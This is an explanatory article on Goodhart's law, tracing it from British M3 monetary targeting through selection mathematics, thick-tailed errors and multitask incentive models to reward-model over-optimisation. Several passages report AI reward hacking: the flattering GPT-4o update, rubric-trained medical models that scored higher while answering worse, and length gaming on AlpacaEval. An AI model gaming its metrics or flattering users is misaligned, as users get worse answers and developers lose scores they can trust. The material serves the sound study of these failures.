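# Metric gaming under optimisation pressure and how to test proxy metrics

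## What a proxy metric is and what it means to optimise against one

A proxy metric is a number that people use in place of a quality that is impossible or too expensive to measure directly. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and AI developers use predicted ratings as a proxy for helpfulness. A proxy can track the quality well while people only observe it, then stop tracking it once they try to change it. The best-known name for this change, Goodhart's law, comes from an episode in British monetary policy.

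In October 1968 the Bank of England set up a group to find out whether the quantity of money in the economy was steadily related to incomes. According to the historical chapter *The 1981 Budget*, the group reported in 1970 that the demand for money was fairly stable and that changes in the money stock had come before changes in incomes. The Bank based a policy on these findings. In 1971 it removed the old controls on bank lending, and in March 1972 the Bank and the Treasury adopted an unpublished target of 20 per cent growth over the financial year for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. M3 grew by 27 per cent that year, and by December 1973, when the government in effect abandoned the policy, it had grown by 72 per cent, far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain.

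Critics blamed lax policy. Charles Goodhart, the main author of the 1970 report, attributed much of it to banks' new freedom to compete. Banks bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight away, which increased M3 without anyone buying anything.

The Bank then tried to hold the number down by penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, a scheme known as the "corset". Banks moved lending to their overseas branches and to markets outside the M3 count. The scheme's designers knew its effect on the statistics was cosmetic. When the government dropped it for good in June 1980, the Bank expected about 3 per cent of growth to return to the count, and sterling M3 rose by 5 per cent in July alone. Narrow money (M1), which the Bank recorded but did not target in those years, kept its relation to national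 income through the 1970s.

### Terms

The goal is the quality that people care about, which here is steady prices and incomes. M3 was the proxy metric. The discrepancy is the proxy's value minus the goal's value, measured on a common scale. If a pupil's test score puts her at the 80th percentile and her real grasp of the subject would put her at the 65th, the discrepancy is 15 points. A constant discrepancy does little harm. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees high still shows which room is warmer. A discrepancy becomes harmful when it grows or differs between the things that people are comparing.

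A monitored metric is one that somebody records but does not use for training, selection, pay, publication or any other decision. An optimised metric is one that a person, an organisation or an algorithm acts to raise (or to lower, where less is better, as with M3). Optimisation pressure is how strongly the metric drives behaviour or selection. Metric gaming means improving the metric without a matching gain in the goal, and it can happen without bad intent. A bank that booked a loan through its Paris branch was gaming M3 even if nobody there was thinking about M3.

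Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise the same idea in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each possible state *s* of a system has a true value *G(s)*, which the decision-maker does not know well enough to act on, and a metric value *M(s)*, which the decision-maker can act on. The decision-maker picks a threshold *c* and accepts only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Raising *c* increases the optimisation pressure, and the important question is how this affects *G* among the accepted states.

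### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1975, Goodhart wrote in a half-joking footnote to a conference paper that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He had in mind equations for the demand for money, which were failing across most of the developed world. The worst failure nearly always affected the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

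The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related view in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes. The more that people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, Campbell wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher who documented the practice believed that some of these confessions were false. The practice distorted both the clearance rate and sentencing. Campbell conceded that most of this evidence was anecdotal.

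The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. "When a measure becomes a target," she wrote, "it ceases to be a good measure." She published it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities, building on a chapter by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about a student.

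Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's is about a statistical regularity, and it can hold even when nobody acts dishonestly. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes it as a breakdown in inference when the rules of a system change, and contrasts it with Campbell's interest in participants who exploit the metric. Campbell's claim requires people with something at stake, and it adds that the activity gets worse along with the metric, a harm Goodhart's leaves out. Strathern's version is a slogan that drops Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", which suggests that a measure goes bad as soon as anyone targets it. Measurements on AI systems show that this is too strong.

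### Four ways for the link to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four variants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, announced their work in *New paper* (2018), which illustrates each variant with basketball, mostly with height as the proxy metric and skill as the goal.

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the error in the proxy. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player in the game, who stands 6'3".
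- Extremal: at extreme values, the conditions that tied the proxy to the goal may no longer hold. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone moves the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball. (Here height is the goal and skill the proxy.)
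- Adversarial: someone with other aims learns which metric counts and acts on that knowledge. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

The variants arise under different conditions. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, without any intervention in the system. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that regressional failure is unavoidable, because every inexact metric has some error to select for. A causal failure requires the decision-maker to intervene, and an adversarial one requires a second party. Several variants can occur together. M3 looks like such a case, because the Bank's own deregulation changed how deposits were created, and the banks then found ways round the corset.

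An online reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law, and that the list omits several kinds of failure that are easier to describe as conflicts between a principal, who sets a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The first objection is correct under the literal wording of Goodhart's footnote, because the relationship between height and skill doesn't collapse when a coach picks tall players. Height still predicts skill across the population as well as it did before, and the chosen players are better on average than the rest, though not as good as their height suggests. The variant still belongs in any practical account, because the gap between the chosen players' predicted and actual skill grows as selection gets stricter, and anyone who takes the top scores at face value will be too optimistic.

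### Reward models, best-of-n, KL divergence and benchmarks

In AI training, unlike in central banking, researchers can apply optimisation pressure in known amounts. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, written when GPT-3 was the company's main language model, explains the tools for doing this.

Developers want a model to give helpful and accurate answers, but having people check every answer is slow and expensive. So they collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Its predictions serve as the proxy metric. Developers can then train the first model with reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training shifts it towards answers that score well.

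In *Lecture 9* of a course on these methods, Nathan Lambert describes a public failure of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, with a reward based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. That signal overpowered the main rewards during training. The updated model would validate nearly anything, including one user's feeling of being a god and a prophet. The new version did well on standard benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and withdrew it on 28 April.

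Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised model improves on the proxy, even on fresh examples. More held-out data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem with GPT-4o, because the scores accurately measured the wrong thing.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise. The developer has the model make *n* attempts at an answer, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The model does not change, and a larger *n* applies more optimisation pressure.

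Researchers usually compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning using KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. It is zero for an unchanged model. If a developer keeps only outputs from a set that the original model produces one time in a hundred, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 0.6 nats for 4 attempts, 3.2 for 64 and 10 for about 60,000. Each further nat requires nearly three times as many attempts, so best-of-n suits only light optimisation pressure.

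These units let us test Strathern's slogan. With WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that browsed the web to answer questions, even best-of-4 made people noticeably happier with the answers. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically push reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Over that whole range the reward model was a target, yet it was still a good enough measure to improve the product. A proxy can therefore remain useful under some optimisation pressure and fail under more, though the figure of 10 nats applies to those models and should not be assumed for current ones.

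A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. It can start out as a monitored metric, but it becomes an optimised one when developers use its scores to choose between versions of a model. This happened to AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model judges chat answers. According to Lambert, longer answers raised scores so much that AlpacaEval added a correction for length.

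### Drift, pressure and speed

A metric can also lose its meaning when nobody is optimising against it. Manheim's causes of failure include continuing to use a once-useful measure after conditions have changed. This is drift, in which the population or the definition changes and the old relation between the metric and the goal no longer holds.

Manheim's classroom example shows the difference between drift and the response to pressure. Students who sit near the front tend to get better grades. If the school replaces its rows of desks with round tables, seat position stops predicting grades even though no one was using it for anything. This is drift, and it would spoil a metric whether it was merely monitored or optimised. If a teacher instead moves the weakest students to the front, hoping to raise their grades, or announces that part of the grade will depend on where people sit, the relation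 breaks because someone acted on it, which can happen only to an optimised metric.

Drift and optimisation pressure look alike because both can make a metric less informative. The natural check is to compare the metric over the same period with another of the same quality that nobody targeted. Drift should damage both metrics, while optimisation pressure should damage only the targeted one. By this check, M3 failed because of optimisation pressure, since M1 stayed informative.

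But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because M3 included the interest-bearing deposits that banks began competing for after 1971. Deregulation would probably have inflated those deposits even without an M3 target, so some of the damage may have been drift rather than a result of targeting. The corset years are better evidence, since banks had little reason to keep loans out of the count other than the Bank's penalties on what was counted. Goodhart's observation that the central bank's chosen measure fared worst in country after country is also better evidence.

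It remains to say what it means for one metric to fail faster than another. Faster can mean per month, which is what matters to someone deciding how long to trust a leaderboard. It can also mean per unit of pressure, which is a property of the metric itself. Call this second quantity fragility: how far the metric departs from the goal under a given amount of pressure. As a rough approximation,

growth in discrepancy per month ≈ drift per month + fragility × pressure added per month.

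For a monitored metric the last term is zero. For an optimised one, the two meanings of "faster", per nat and per month, can rank metrics in opposite orders. Without drift, a metric B that gains 4 points of discrepancy per nat is more fragile than a metric A that gains 1. But if developers put 2 nats a month into A and 0.25 into B, A's discrepancy grows by 2 points a month and B's by 1, and someone who measured only change over time would conclude that A was the worse metric. Nats are also an imperfect basis for comparing fragility. OpenAI found that at small KL budgets best-of-n improves more per nat than reinforcement learning does, so the comparison is safest when both metrics have faced the same optimisation method.

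## How choosing the highest scores widens the gap

When a company interviews ten applicants and hires the top scorer, that person tends to be worse than their score suggests, even if nobody lied and the scores are right on average. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

### The gap when everything is normal

In this model, each candidate's metric value is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the error, or the discrepancy between the metric and the goal. G and ξ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates picked at random therefore have an average discrepancy of 0.

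We now take n candidates and keep the one with the highest M. The variances of G and ξ add up to 2, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of n normal values lies on average mₙ standard deviations above the mean. For ten values, mₙ is 1.539, according to R Documentation's *Expected Value of Order Statistics for Random Sample from Standard Normal Distribution*. The winner's M therefore averages √2 × 1.539, or about 2.18. Since G and ξ have the same distribution and enter M in the same way, each accounts on average for half of any given M. The winner's G and its discrepancy therefore each average 1.09.

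| Candidates | Pressure (nats) | Winner's M | Winner's G | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The discrepancy grows without limit as n rises, but slowly, because mₙ grows roughly as √(2 ln n). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles the discrepancy. G rises too, and the top scorer among 1,000 has a G 1.2 standard deviations higher than the top scorer among 10. So choosing by M is still right, even though M overstates the winner's quality.

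A metric's measured fragility also depends on how much optimisation pressure it is already under. In the table, the discrepancy grows by 0.78 per nat over the first 1.4 nats but by only 0.27 per nat between 10 and 1,000 candidates. If two metrics had identical errors, the one already under more pressure when measurement began would look less fragile.

A more accurate metric has a smaller gap. If ρ is the correlation between M and G across all candidates, the winner's G averages ρmₙ and its M averages mₙ/ρ. With ρ = 0.9, the best of ten candidates has an average M of 1.71 and an average G of 1.38. If ρ is known, multiplying the winner's M by ρ² corrects for the gap, which halves M in the equal-variance case. But finding ρ requires measuring G for at least some candidates.

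### The winner's curse

The same arithmetic is better known as the winner's curse in auctions. Several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each bids its own estimate. The bids differ only in their errors, so the company that overestimates most wins and pays too much. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the winner's curse and the gap in best-of-n from one formula. Precision does little to help a bidder win. A company with a perfect estimate beats nine rivals only if all nine guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

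*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a manager who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option that looks best should expect to be disappointed. With three equally good options, and estimates that have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks as the options differ more, so it is largest when choosing the wrong option matters least. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of picking the best option rises from 33 to 73 per cent. When they differ by 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92 per cent. The 0.54 and 0.21 come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which replaced the original 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

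Overestimating the winner is also a different mistake from picking the wrong candidate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities a firm may care about after an A/B test, an experiment that compares versions of a product. In the ten-candidate example above, the winner on average scores 2.18 and is worth 1.09, while the truly best candidate is worth 1.54.

- The winner's score exceeds its own true value by 1.09.
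- It exceeds the true value of the best candidate by 0.64.
- The firm loses 0.45 by not having picked the best candidate. This is its regret, and it always equals the difference between the other two numbers.

No single correction served all three purposes in their simulations. Picking the option with the highest average kept regret lowest. Cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its performance on another, gave the least biased predictions when the options were similar, but the uncorrected average was best when they were far apart. Removing bias also makes an estimate noisier, which can leave a firm unable to tell whether a new version beats the old one.

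Cross-fitting measures the winner again, which removes only the part of the error that changes between measurements. Arbuzov divides a judge's error into noise, which is new each time, and bias, which stays with the judge. If a judge overrates long answers, it will overrate a long answer again when it rescores it. Adding judges reduces bias only as far as their biases differ. Arbuzov calculates that twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, though their average has only 29 per cent of one judge's noise. If such a panel scored the same answer twice, the two averages would be close, but both would be nearly as biased as one judge's score.

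Fresh measurements can be revealing but can also be hard to interpret, as a small experiment by Metoyer (2026) shows. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* describes a search for bonus rewards that would help a learning program solve small grid-world puzzles. Random search and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates later candidates near earlier successes, each tried 120 candidates. Each candidate's score was its average learning performance on two tasks, with three training runs per task. Metoyer then retested the top three candidates from each method with ten fresh runs per task.

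On the retest, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell, by 0.120, 0.096 and 0.179, while those of the three random-search finalists rose, by 0.022, 0.042 and 0.108. Every CMA-ES finalist had scored higher than every random-search finalist before the retest, but all three scored lower than every random-search finalist afterwards.

Metoyer suggests, only as an after-the-fact explanation, that the winner's curse affected the stronger search more, and points out that the curse does not predict the rises among the random-search finalists. Those finalists were also the top three of 120 noisy scores, so their scores should have fallen too, if by less. The two groups were retested with different random seeds, which may explain part of the pattern, and differences between processors added noise. Metoyer tested neither explanation. In a final comparison with 20 new runs per task, the chosen CMA-ES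 reward showed no statistically clear advantage over the random-search one on the two tasks used in the search, so the search scores had exaggerated its lead. It was still useful, because it did better on a third task that neither search had used (0.457 against 0.298).

### Thick tails

All the calculations above assume normal errors, which make hard selection unusually safe. Large normal errors are very rare, and still larger ones are much rarer. Thomas and Kwa (2023) illustrate this in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*: of values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in a hundred exceed 5. A very high M is therefore unlikely to come from error alone, and most likely comes from a fairly good candidate with fairly good luck.

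Under a power law, extreme values become rare much more slowly. If the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³, more than half of the values above 4 are also above 5. A very high M then usually comes from one enormous error and depends little on G.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) generalise this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They also start from M = G + ξ with independent error, keep only the share α of candidates with the highest M, and study the correlation between M and G among those kept. As α shrinks, the correlation can go to zero, so that pushing M higher becomes useless (the weak Goodhart's law), or turn negative, so that pushing M higher makes G worse (the strong version).

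Normal errors produce only a very weak form of this effect. The correlation goes to zero, but after an early drop it falls extremely slowly. In the equal-variance example it is 0.71 across all candidates, 0.38 in the top tenth, 0.30 in the top hundredth and still about 0.19 in the top millionth. Much of this decline occurs because the selected candidates have nearly the same M, so M is little help in ranking them, even though as a group they keep getting better as selection tightens.

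Exponential errors are the borderline case. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exponential errors are memoryless, so candidates that clear the selection threshold exceed it by the same amount on average, however large an error they needed to reach it. Once the threshold is high enough, a selected candidate's M therefore carries no information about G, and the average G stops rising.

With power-law errors, the larger the error a candidate needs to pass, the further its error exceeds that minimum on average, which can make the correlation negative. Suppose the bar is 10 and the error's density falls as 1/x⁴. A worthless candidate, with G = 0, needs an error of at least 10. Errors that large average 15, so M also averages 15. The best possible candidate, with G = 1, needs an error of only 9. Errors above 9 average 13.5, and adding G gives an average M of 14.5. Among those who pass,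 the worst candidates therefore score higher on average than the best. As the bar rises, the average G of the selected group first climbs, then falls back to the population average.

Based on results like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when errors are thick-tailed, selecting a smaller share than α = √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive, where ρ is the correlation between the metric and the goal. The smallest share this supports is about the top 49 per cent at a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few metrics outside physics reach.

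This would be far too strict as a general limit. For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough guide is that M stays informative while α is above exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by that of the goal. That allows selecting the top 12 per cent at a correlation of 0.9 and about the top 2 in 100 billion at 0.99. When both goal and error follow power laws and the goal's tail is thicker, the correlation among the selected tends to 1, so M becomes a better guide the harder people select on it. When the error's tail is thicker, the harm can still start late. In one of their examples it began at around the top one in four million, where the rule would have given one in 256. The correlation that people usually report for a metric therefore doesn't determine how hard they can safely select on it.

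Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that in best-of-64, about half of the winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores. A fault confined to that 1 per cent barely changes an average over all scores, so ordinary testing can easily miss it. They also prove that, for a goal with a fixed maximum and independent error, the effect of increasing n depends on the tails of the error. The winner's true value approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off with exponential-type tails, and eventually falls back to the average with thicker tails. That fall can come very late. In their simulations, one thick-tailed error looked harmless up to n = 512, so a trial with a few hundred candidates cannot establish that a metric is safe to use with a few thousand.

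Their theorem also applies to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results for log-normal errors. In those results, the goal rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang warned that the computation might be unreliable. If the second rise is real, the theorem implies that the goal must still eventually return to its average.

Thick tails change the gap's effect on the goal and also make the gap larger. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) considers someone who tries many small changes to a piece of work and keeps the one that raises its score most. It derives that when gains follow a power law, the typical best gain from K tries grows as a power of K. If the chance of a gain above x falls as 1/x³, going from 10 tries to 1,000 multiplies the best gain by about 4.6. In the normal model, the winner's score only about doubled.

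Thick-tailed scores also undermine KL divergence as a limit on the damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a model's scores have a thick-tailed distribution, some trained version of it reaches any average score with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. This version produces outputs that score above some huge value t with probability c/t. That adds about c to the average score however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks as t grows. Nearly all outputs are the same as before, so users gain nothing. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids this problem for a broad family of thick tails, because its score can grow no faster than a power of ln n.

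### When the error depends on the goal

In all of these results, if the error is independent of G, the selected group can never be worse on average than a random draw. A better candidate needs less luck to clear any given bar, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Under the strong Goodhart's law, selecting harder can still lower the group's average G, but not below that of a random draw. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post thought "catastrophic" was too strong a word for ending up where one began. One of the pair replied that a model no better than the untrained one is a bad result for a company paying for alignment training.

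Without independence the floor disappears, and a small change can be enough to remove it. Kwa and colleagues give an example with a normal goal and normal errors of standard deviation 2. If the errors are independent, harder selection raises the goal without limit. If the error is then removed for every candidate whose G is more than 1 away from the average, the metric becomes more accurate and remains unbiased at every level of G. Yet under extreme selection the average G of the winners falls back to 0, because only candidates with G near the average have errors big enough to produce an extreme score.

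Gui and colleagues prove the general result that when the error is normally distributed but its spread depends on the true value, best-of-n converges, as n grows, on the true value with the widest error spread. If bad candidates have the most erratic scores, the selected candidate is eventually worse than a random pick. This happened in their simulations, including one case where rank accuracy was as high as 0.83.

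Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when the trouble starts for questions with right and wrong answers. Let right answers score higher on average, but let the scores of wrong answers vary more. At small n the higher average decides, and best-of-n improves. At large n the wider spread decides, and wrong answers win. The crossover comes at roughly

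n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ is the mean score, σ its standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. Yano and colleagues present n* as an approximate crossover, not as the best n to use, and a formula this sensitive would be hard to apply with estimated inputs.

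Some kinds of dependence between G and the error ξ are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and examine two cases. In the first, G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high bar m, the average G of those selected is then about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They prove that this average keeps rising with the bar as long as G varies more than the error does (a > b). This condition guarantees that a + c is positive, which means that M and G are positively correlated. In the jointly normal case, any metric with a positive correlation to G will keep selecting for higher G as the bar rises.

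The other case pairs an exponential goal G with a power-law error that tends to be larger where G is small. Here selection drives G down to its minimum. G falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, which is the opposite of what the independent cases would suggest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi rename the outcomes as well, which makes the two papers easy to misread side by side. They look at where the goal ends up, and call the result benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it sinks to its minimum. Applied to the cases above, the two sets of terms come out like this:

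| Goal | Error | Average goal as selection tightens | 2024 term | 2025 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Even spread, 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays flat | Weak | Weak |
| Even spread, 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then returns to average | Strong | Weak |
| Power law | Power law with thinner tail, independent | Rises without limit | None | None |
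| Exponential | Power law, larger where the goal is low | Ends at the minimum | Not covered | Strong |

If the error is independent of the goal, the thickness of its tail relative to the goal's determines whether the goal keeps rising, stalls or falls back to average as selection gets stronger. The goal can end up below average only if the error and the goal are dependent.

For reward models, the evidence suggests that dependence between error and true quality is a bigger worry than thick tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. If tails were thin and errors independent, harder optimisation should never have lowered true quality, but other researchers had measured such declines. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, though they allow that other reward models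 may have thicker tails. Failures at the very top of the scores may be uncommon when n is modest. Gui and colleagues checked 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question, and found few such failures, all in code generation.

There is also reason to expect dependence once people or training processes optimise for a metric. Another reader of Thomas and Kwa's post gave the example of an expert who judges research proposals. The expert's opinion is normally a good guide to quality, but not if a proposal contains skilful psychological manipulation. Somebody has to put effort into producing that kind of error, so it isn't a matter of luck.

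## How effort moves towards what is scored

Selection can only pick among candidates that already exist. A second mechanism appears when the people or programs being scored can change what they do. They move effort from work that isn't scored to work that is. The score can then be misleading even if it measures the scored work perfectly.

### Paying for one task out of several

Economists first explained this shift of effort in employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the tests.

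In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2). The school benefits from both but can measure only the first, with some noise. It pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the school's gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost to the teacher rises with effort on it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure.

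With a noiseless measure, the denominator is 1. If B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are also 1, the best rate is 1 − C₁₂. If the tasks are unrelated (C₁₂ = 0), the rate is 1. If they are substitutes, meaning work on one makes the other harder, the rate falls; for example, it is 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5. If they are complements and C₁₂ is −0.5, the rate rises to 1.5. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these links to those between different aspects of an AI model's output.

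Rewarding a measured task can draw all effort away from an unmeasured one when the two are perfect substitutes for the worker. For example, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure care, and the job is worthless without care. How burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on the total hours. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then makes an hour spent on it pay better than an hour spent on care, so care gets no hours. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either and is willing to split the hours as the homeowner asks. The fixed fee is therefore the best contract, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

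Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and this result depends on that assumption. They also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest.

A measure can also go wrong by counting something worthless. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts generally fall short of the ideal when pay depends on something other than the employer's objective, even if workers don't mind risk. Suppose a salesperson can put effort into lasting sales, worth 1 per unit of effort, or into sales that customers will cancel, worth nothing. The commission counts both, and effort e on either costs e²/2. At a commission of 1, the salesperson puts 1 unit into each, creating a value of 1 at a cost of 1, so there is no net gain. Halving the commission gives a value of 0.5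 at a cost of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25. Ideally, all the effort would go into lasting sales, for a net gain of 0.5. The best response to a distorted measure is therefore to pay less for it, though in this example that still loses half the possible gain.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multi-task model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An output has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The developer values dimension i at wᵢ, and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ. The system has a fixed budget of effort, and each dimension improves with effort at a diminishing rate.

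The alignment gap, λ, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. Near 0, the system acts on the developer's values, and near 1 it acts only on the score. In between, it behaves as if a scored dimension were worth λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unscored one (1 − λ)wᵢ. Dividing by the true value wᵢ gives the distortion index:

- Dᵢ = λ·rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a scored dimension
- Dᵢ = 1 − λ for an unscored dimension

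Suppose there are two dimensions, each with a value of 1, and only the first counts towards the score, with a weight of 1. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, the effort budget is 1 and λ is 0.5. The system then behaves as if the dimensions were worth 1 and 0.5, which are also their indexes. With square-root returns, effort divides in proportion to the squares of these values, 1 to 0.25, so the first dimension gets 0.8 and the second 0.2. The ideal split is 0.5 each. Compared with the ideal, the score is 26 per cent higher, at 0.894 rather than 0.707, and total quality is 5 per cent lower, at 1.342 rather than 1.414.

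Changing λ in the same example gives:

| λ | Effort, scored / unscored | Score against ideal | Total quality against ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 / 0.39 | +10% | −0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 / 0.20 | +26% | −5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 / 0.01 | +41% | −23% |
| 1 (limit) | 1.00 / 0.00 | +41% | −29% |

Shifting a little effort from the ideal split towards what is scored barely lowers quality, because at that split the last bit of effort on each dimension adds the same small amount to quality. Once most of the effort has shifted, moving the rest barely raises the score and lowers quality quickly.

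Wang and Huang prove that unscored dimensions get less effort than is ideal, and that total quality falls short of the ideal. They conclude that reward hacking, their term for metric gaming by AI systems, is a "structural equilibrium" rather than a bug that developers can fix.

But the proof compares the system with the best possible use of the same total effort, and few systems start there. If the system in the example had begun with 0.1 of its effort on the scored dimension and 0.9 on the other, moving to 0.8 and 0.2 would have raised total quality by 6 per cent. Training may also increase total effort, and an 11 per cent increase would make up for the whole 5 per cent loss. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether quality fell while a score was rising.

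All dimensions draw on one budget, so a dimension's index is meaningful only relative to the others. Wang and Huang nevertheless state that, when returns are the same everywhere, a scored dimension gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. The example contradicts this, since the first dimension has an index of exactly 1 and gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. Cutting its score weight to 0.5 lowers the index to 0.75, but the dimension still gets 0.69. In the original example, the threshold for too much effort is about 0.79.

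The inputs are also hard to obtain. Developers can estimate rᵢ by changing outputs slightly and watching the score, and λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. For wᵢ, they have to ask experts or users what each dimension is worth, and they can't ask about dimensions nobody has thought of. All unscored dimensions have the same index, 1 − λ, so the index can't show which of them will degrade most.

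Dimensions can also differ in their returns to effort. If a little effort is enough to get spelling right, spelling may stay good with too little effort for accuracy. And where dimensions are complements, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, effort on the scored one can also improve the unscored one. Wang and Huang accept that this weakens the distortion, though they expect some to remain.

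### What happens when a checklist is the reward

Wang and Huang ran no experiments, but training against rubrics is close to the set-up they describe. A rubric is a checklist for one question. A language model judges whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the items met.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes using rubrics to train small open models on medical questions. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on rubrics of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, its answers were four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

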